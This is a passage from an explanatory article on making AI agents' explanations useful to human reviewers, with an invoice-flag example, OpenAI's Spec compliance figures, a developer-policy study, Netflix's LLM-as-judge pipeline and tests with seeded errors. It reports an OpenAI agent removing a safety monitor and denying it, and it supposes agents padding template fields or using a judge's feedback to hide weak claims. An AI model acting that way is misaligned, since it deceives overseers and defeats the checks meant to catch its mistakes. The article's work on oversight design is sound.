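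It is hard to tell how much difference these principles make. OpenAI tested how well its models complied with an earlier Spec and found 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests range from safety to tone, so they don't show how often a model mentions a file it couldn't open. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before it released that version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

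A general principle also leaves out what the company knows about its own work. A model could follow "be honest about uncertainty" by writing that prices sometimes change, without telling the clerk that price amendments arrive in a particular mailbox. The company has to add an instruction to mention the mailbox. Specific instructions can help, as they did when OpenAI's coding agent reduced the GPT-6.2 models' omissions. But the person who writes them is often a software developer who has never done the reviewer's job.

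### Developers who received written guidance

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers receive written principles. In two experiments, 194 graduate students designed explanations for a hypothetical device that screens photos of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can damage sight. About half had worked, interned or done research as software engineers, and 63% had done so in data science. They had attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI, and the task took about eight hours.

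Each participant wrote general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result. In the first experiment, 124 people received a policy as guidance. Some got only a one-sentence request for clear, plain-language explanations, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied whether the policy gave its purpose as helping people work with the AI, gave it as preserving people's dignity, or gave no purpose.

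These differences had little effect. Participants mostly reported what they knew how to produce, such as accuracy tables. Of the explanations of individual results, 98% marked the parts of the photo that had influenced the model, often without guidance on how to interpret the marks. Participants rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although even the short policy required this. Many rated their own work as compliant when it clearly wasn't.

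In the second experiment, the course graded 70 people on whether they followed the detailed policy. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 20% properly reported what personal data the device used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged readers to report problems without saying where. The explanations were not much easier for the intended readers to use:

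| | Policy as guidance | Policy enforced by grades |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of individual results that required machine-learning expertise | 87.7% | 85.7% |

The second group also knew exactly whom to write for (nurses or volunteers for the general information, patients for the individual results), so grading may not account for all of the rise in compliance. Knowing the audience should also have made the explanations more useful, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. However, the researchers judged usefulness themselves instead of asking nurses and patients to use the explanations. They had interviewed medical professionals and patients beforehand, but a nurse might have been more forgiving. Developers at a real medical company would also be more likely to know the subject or be able to ask someone who did.

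One participant objected that "engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems". A company could respond by having an experienced clerk and the developer write the instructions for invoice flags together. The clerk knows where amendments appear and can reject a chart that doesn't help with the decision.

### Templates, and how they fail

A template gives the agent fixed fields to fill in, such as source records, comparison baseline, confidence and gaps. Software can easily detect an empty field, so the agent can't leave one out unnoticed. But the agent may fill in every field without helping the reader, just as the graded students satisfied a list of requirements without helping theirs.

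For invoice 4471, every field could look complete and still mislead the clerk:

| Field | What the agent enters | What software can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Contract, clause 7.2 | The clause exists and contains €40.00 | The clause covers a different product |
| Baseline | Contract price of €40.00 | The figure matches the database | A later amendment replaced it |
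| Confidence | 62 of the last 100 flags were right | The figure matches the log | The log counts every accepted flag as right |
| Gaps | Three files would not open | The log shows three failures | The agent never looked for the mailbox |

The confidence field could become misleading over time. If clerks accept flags without checking them and each acceptance is logged as a success, the agent's recorded accuracy will rise, which gives clerks another reason not to check.

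Software should fill in as much of the template as it can. It can copy the two prices from the records, calculate the €8,200 difference and list the files that failed to open. The model writes only what software can't, such as why the contract price should apply to this order. That gives the model fewer chances to make things up, and readers can tell which part is its judgment.

The template also needs to accept "not checked" and "not found" as answers. If the software rejects flags without a source, the agent has a reason to supply any document that fits the field. Developers should be especially careful about this if they also train the agent on how often its templates pass.

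### A second model that rejects poor explanations

Netflix uses a language model as a judge of other models' explanations. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how the company tested short messages that tell viewers why a show might suit them, for instance because it resembles one they have watched. The process has four steps:

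1. One model writes the explanation.
2. The judge checks it against each criterion and gives a reason for any failure.
3. The first model revises the explanation using that reason, up to three times.
4. If the explanation still fails, the system drops it.

More than 75% of explanations passed within this limit. In a test with 1,000 explanations and four writing models, the three stronger models made most of their gains in the first three or four revisions. Fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations passed even after twelve revisions, so adding a judge can't make up for a weak writing model.

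Netflix first had people label about 900 explanations and give a reason for each failure. It then adjusted the judge's instructions when the judge reached the wrong verdict or rejected a bad explanation for the wrong reason. A wrong reason matters because it leads the writing model to try to fix a problem that isn't there. On two of the three essential criteria, this method caught more bad explanations than correcting verdicts alone. There was little room for improvement on the third. People also rated about 300 new explanations a week during the tests to catch any decline in the judge's accuracy.

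The company tested the system for five weeks with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched more shows that were new to them than members who saw none, and more of their browsing sessions ended in playing something. These results measure whether people followed recommendations, not whether they chose better shows. A viewer who picks a bad film also loses far less than a company that wrongly holds a payment.

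Repeated revision is riskier when the recommendation itself is wrong. Suppose the contract clause that the agent cites doesn't apply to invoice 4471, so no honest explanation could support the flag. If the judge misses such a mistake 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of four drafts passes is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. Revisions add little risk if the judge misses the same mistake every time. But if the agent uses the judge's comments to hide the weakness, the risk could be higher than 34%. The judge should therefore see the contract and the access log as well as the text, and a factual failure should stop the flag for investigation rather than prompt a rewording.

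Dropping a failed explanation is also less safe for invoices than for film recommendations. Netflix can still show the film without a message, but the clerk would get a flag with no explanation. If the company dropped the flag too, it could lose the €8,200. It could instead send the clerk the facts that software has confirmed, with a note that the agent couldn't support its conclusion.

### Testing explanations with seeded errors

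A completed template and a judge's approval don't show that the clerk can catch a mistake. The company can test this by seeding errors, which means putting known mistakes into test flags and seeing how clerks respond. Some test flags should cite a clause for the wrong product or a contract that a newer one has replaced. For others, the company can hide an amendment from the agent but leave it where the clerk could find it. Every field should be filled in, since an empty one would alert the clerk to the error.

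The test needs correct flags as well, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose clerks review 100 test flags in each of three formats, with 62 correct flags and 38 seeded errors in each set. The company assigns the formats at random, and these are the invented results:

| | Bare flag | Persuasive paragraph | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, of 38 | 27 | 18 | 32 |
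| Correct flags accepted, of 62 | 50 | 59 | 57 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 77 | 77 | 89 |
| Minutes per flag | 15 | 4 | 5 |

The paragraph saves 11 minutes compared with the bare flag without reducing accuracy, but clerks who read it miss more than half of the errors. The company would not see this problem if it looked only at correct decisions and time. Whether the missed errors are acceptable depends on how serious a wrong hold is.

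The template does best here, but the difference between the 32 of 38 errors caught with it and the 27 caught with the bare flag could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 150 seeded errors in each format to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size. It can still learn from a smaller test by looking at which errors clerks missed. If they caught every wrong product but hardly any hidden amendments, the gaps field isn't working.

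The test errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, so the best source is past flags that turned out to be wrong. An obvious error, such as a contract from the wrong company, would make any explanation format look good. Clerks should know that tests take place, but not which flags are tests. The payment software must keep test flags from delaying real payments. Because clerks may check more carefully when they expect tests, the company should also compare the results with how often clerks catch errors in ordinary work.

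The company can give the same flags to the judge model. If the judge passes errors that clerks catch, its approval shouldn't replace their check. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the template or the records the agent can open. It should use new errors each time so that neither the clerks nor the developers can prepare for them.
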